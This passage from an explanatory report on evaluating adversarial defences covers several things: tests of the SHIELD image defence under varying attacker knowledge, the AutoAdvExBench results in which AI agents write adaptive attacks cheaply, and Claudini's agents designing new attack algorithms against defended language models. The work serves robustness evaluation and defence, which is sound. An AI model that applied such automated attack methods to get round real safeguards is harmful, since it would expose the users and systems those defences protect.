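Secrecy gave almost complete protection against an attacker who needed a particular label and had none of the models. It gave much less protection against one who would accept any wrong label, whose one-step attack still cut accuracy by about two thirds. Saying only that SHIELD "resists" or "fails against" a limited-knowledge attacker would hide this difference.

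Hiding one model out of four was useless, since an attacker who controls three votes wins whatever the fourth model answers. More surprisingly, when the attacker knew only one model, the vote gave the attacker's chosen label in about a quarter of cases, even though images built against that model made any of the others give that label at most 2.8% of the time. The other three probably often disagreed, which left a tie that the attacker's label sometimes won. An attacker who knew two models would have two votes and would win whenever the other two disagreed.

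Hiding the models also gave only limited protection. Images built against three of the models made the fourth, tested alone, give the attacker's chosen label 29.8% of the time on average, compared with 1.4% for images built against only one. Cornelius suggests that models trained in the same way tend to make the same errors.

In a revised version of the study, the many-step attack got its chosen label 64.3% of the time when the attacker knew all four models, and never when the attacker had no parameters. Accuracy was 20.3% with one model known and 1.7% with four. Secrecy helped against this attacker in both versions, but the success rate for nominally the same white-box attack on the same defence was 99.4% in the earlier version and 64.3% in the revised one.

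Cornelius also found that SHIELD's published results depended on the designers' evaluation code, which cropped the edges off each image before classifying it. Adversarial images that worked on Cornelius's own copy of SHIELD failed on the public code, but worked again once Cornelius turned the cropping off. In private correspondence, the designers confirmed that much of the robustness they had attributed to compression in their original static tests came from the cropping. An attacker who knows about a fixed crop can allow for it, so the cropping was a poor basis for security.

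### AI agents that write adaptive attacks

Adapting an attack to a new defence used to take an expert, and the shortage of experts gave weak defences some protection. AutoAdvExBench tests how well AI agents can do this job. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences of image classifiers with public code that still ran. They found 51 implementations from 46 papers and added 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness.

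For each defence, an agent must alter 1,000 images within a fixed limit. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its normal accuracy. A defence that normally gets 90% of images right is broken at 44%, so a broken defence may still classify many images correctly. They warn that an agent's success isn't a definitive break of the published defence, because their copies of the defences may have used poor settings.

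The agent works through four tasks. It gets the defence running as a function that takes images and returns probabilities, makes that function differentiable so that gradients are available, tries a one-step attack, and then extends this to many steps. In the version of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got this far with the 51 research defences:

| Task completed | Defences |
|---|---|
| Defence runs as a usable function | 31 |
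| Function is differentiable | 22 |
| One-step attack works | 13 |
| Many-step attack works | 11 |

Half of the agent's 40 failures came at the first task, before it had attacked anything. None of the agents tested could break any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, mainly because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Old, untidy code was protecting many of these defences, and that protection is unlikely to last as agents get better at programming. Masked gradients may be a more lasting obstacle, because the agent never found the right fix when the gradient pointed in a useless direction.

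In the latest published results, from July 2025, Carlini and colleagues' strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. The best single agent in the March version had broken 21% of the research defences, so the rate was rising quickly. Agents have had well over a year to improve since then.

These attacks were also very cheap. In the March version, the models cost between $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the research defences, so each break cost about $4.

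*Claudini* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, but its agents design new attack algorithms instead of attacking one defence at a time. They started from a library of more than 30 published methods, tested each new idea with a fixed amount of computing, and produced algorithms that outperformed all of the originals. Some of these also worked on a defended model that the agents hadn't used during development. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known methods, and the agents did much worse without the library. The paper argues that such automated adaptive attacks should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

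That seems right for any defence with public code, since an attacker can start the same kind of agent on the day of publication. A zero-knowledge result for such a defence may hold for only the first few days of its use. A private defence could keep its advantage for longer, because an agent would have to learn about it through queries, which cost money and may get the attacker banned. AutoAdvExBench doesn't measure how much longer, because its agents always have the code.

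### Stating a result so that its scope is clear

A useful statement of a result includes the attacker's goal, the permitted changes, what the attacker knew about the defence, how the evaluator used that knowledge, the number of attempts per input, and the number of queries. For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to report failed attempts, running time and cost, so that readers can tell an expensive attack from a cheap one. Few papers do this. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences. Three gave a cost in money, and none measured the human effort involved.

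A detector's result also needs a false-alarm rate. Most published evaluations of agent security leave this out, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*.

In one of Cornelius's tests, the attacker knew that SHIELD compressed its inputs but had none of its models' parameters, and could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255. The attacker used a public network to build a one-step attack, made one attempt on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, and never queried SHIELD. The attack reduced SHIELD's accuracy from 62.8% to 21.9% but never made it output the label the attacker had chosen. The test did not cover attackers who could query SHIELD or train substitute models.
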